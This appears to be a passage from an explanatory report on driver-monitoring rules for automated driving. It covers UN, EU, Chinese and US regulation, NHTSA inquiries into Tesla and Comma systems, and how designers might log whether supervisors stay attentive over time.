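Under Regulation 157, the car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves a warning unanswered for 15 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond to the request, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. A driver watching a film can pass the availability test by blinking and moving normally. The test is reasonable at Level 3, but passing it shows only that the driver is awake and present.

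Under Regulation 171, the warnings become stronger if the driver doesn't respond, and the car must eventually bring itself to a stop.

The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to NTSB. Euro NCAP is a safety-rating programme, so its tests aren't legally binding, but they come closest to addressing the San Antonio crash. They count repeated short glances away from the road, and a driver has to look back at it for 2 seconds to reset the count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it.

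In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In its 2026 report, NTSB says one is urgently needed. It recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

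None of these rules measures how drivers respond after a year of use. A car can meet every time limit on a test track even if its owner later learns to look up just often enough to avoid a warning.

### US inquiries in late 2026

Without a standard, US regulators act mainly through investigations and recalls after crashes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes of cars that had received the recall update. The agency also questioned a part of the update that drivers had to switch on and could easily reverse.

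According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA covered the cabin camera in its own tests and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (almost 99%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers have become more attentive since their cars received the new software.

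The agency has since opened further inquiries, which concern both how drivers behave and what the systems fail to detect:

| Opened | Subject | Number covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Whether the Autopilot recall worked | 2.03 million cars |
| October 2025 | Traffic violations and crashes with Tesla's Full Self-Driving | 2.9 million cars |
| March 2026 | Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | 3.2 million cars |
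| September 2026 | Crashes involving Comma's driver-assistance devices | About 30,000 devices |

Full Self-Driving is a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant supervision. The March inquiry, a more detailed stage of an investigation that began in 2024, will also examine the warnings that drivers receive (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a crash in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016.

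On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked whether regulators had tested the driver monitoring with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) notes that European authorities had already approved Full Self-Driving, based on safety documents that Tesla asked to keep confidential.

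The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people post and share the most striking ones. If they are genuine, though, they show that some drivers can stay asleep long enough for someone to film them.

Eleven days later, NHTSA opened its inquiry into Comma, a company whose device adds automated steering and speed control to ordinary cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that cars using the device had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The crashes also injured 11 people. The agency notes that the company advertised hours of driving "without intervention" while instructing drivers to stay alert.

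The device watches the driver with a camera, but its software is open source and other people distribute modified versions. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that some of the crashes, at least one of them fatal, may have involved such a version. In February 2026, a Toyota running modified software hit an empty police car stopped in Louisiana with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota died. The reports don't establish whether anyone had weakened the driver monitoring. Still, a company can't assume that drivers receive the reminders it tested, so it should record the software version with every crash.

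### What to log

A designer should choose the measures before launch, along with the results that would lead to a change. These five would have revealed most of the problems described above:

| Measure | What to record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time from question to answer, with missing answers counted separately | Answers come too soon for the person to have looked |
| Accuracy | Correct answers, split by whether the usual answer was right | Accuracy falls only when the usual answer is wrong |
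| Answers without looking | Share of answers with no glance at the relevant part of the scene | The share rises with weeks of use |
| Activity between prompts | Where people look and what they do at randomly chosen moments | People return to the task just before a prompt is due |
| Real handoffs | Share of requests answered correctly and in time, and performance afterwards | Performance falls while scores on attention queries stay high |

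A driver who answers without looking may already know the answer, for example because they checked a side road 3 seconds before the question and saw a van waiting there. The log should therefore include glances in the 10 seconds or so before the question. If the driver didn't look then either, a correct answer was probably a guess or a habit.

The designer has to record what people do between prompts at random moments, because recordings triggered by a reminder miss everyone who has learned to avoid reminders. A few seconds of video from random points in each trip would be enough to estimate how much of the time people are inattentive. The designer can also randomly vary the interval between prompts for some users. If their attention stops rising just before the usual prompt time, the users who still get prompts at fixed intervals have probably learned the schedule.

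The log should record the same people over time, because the average across all users can rise even when nobody improves. Suppose new users answer 95% of real requests in time and people with a year's experience answer 85%. If half the users are new, the average is 90%. If strong sales raise the share of new users to 70%, the average rises to 92%, even though each person's performance declines with experience.

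The first review should come within weeks, since the Tesla drivers had changed their behaviour after the first week. Later reviews should look for slower changes. Each software update needs its own comparison, because the Volvo researchers couldn't tell whether updates had caused the differences between their groups.

Responses to real handoffs are the most important measure and the slowest to collect. To detect a fall in successful responses from 98% to 97%, a company would need about 3,800 requests in each period it compares. The 10,000 cars in the earlier example, which together make 100 requests a day, would take 38 days to produce that many, and a control room with one handoff a month would take more than 300 years.

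A small operation therefore has to rely on drills. It can stage a realistic handoff without warning, with a second person ready to step in, and compare the result with the supervisor's recent answers to attention queries. If supervisors who answer the queries well do no better in the drills than those who answer badly, the queries aren't measuring readiness, and the designer should change or remove them.
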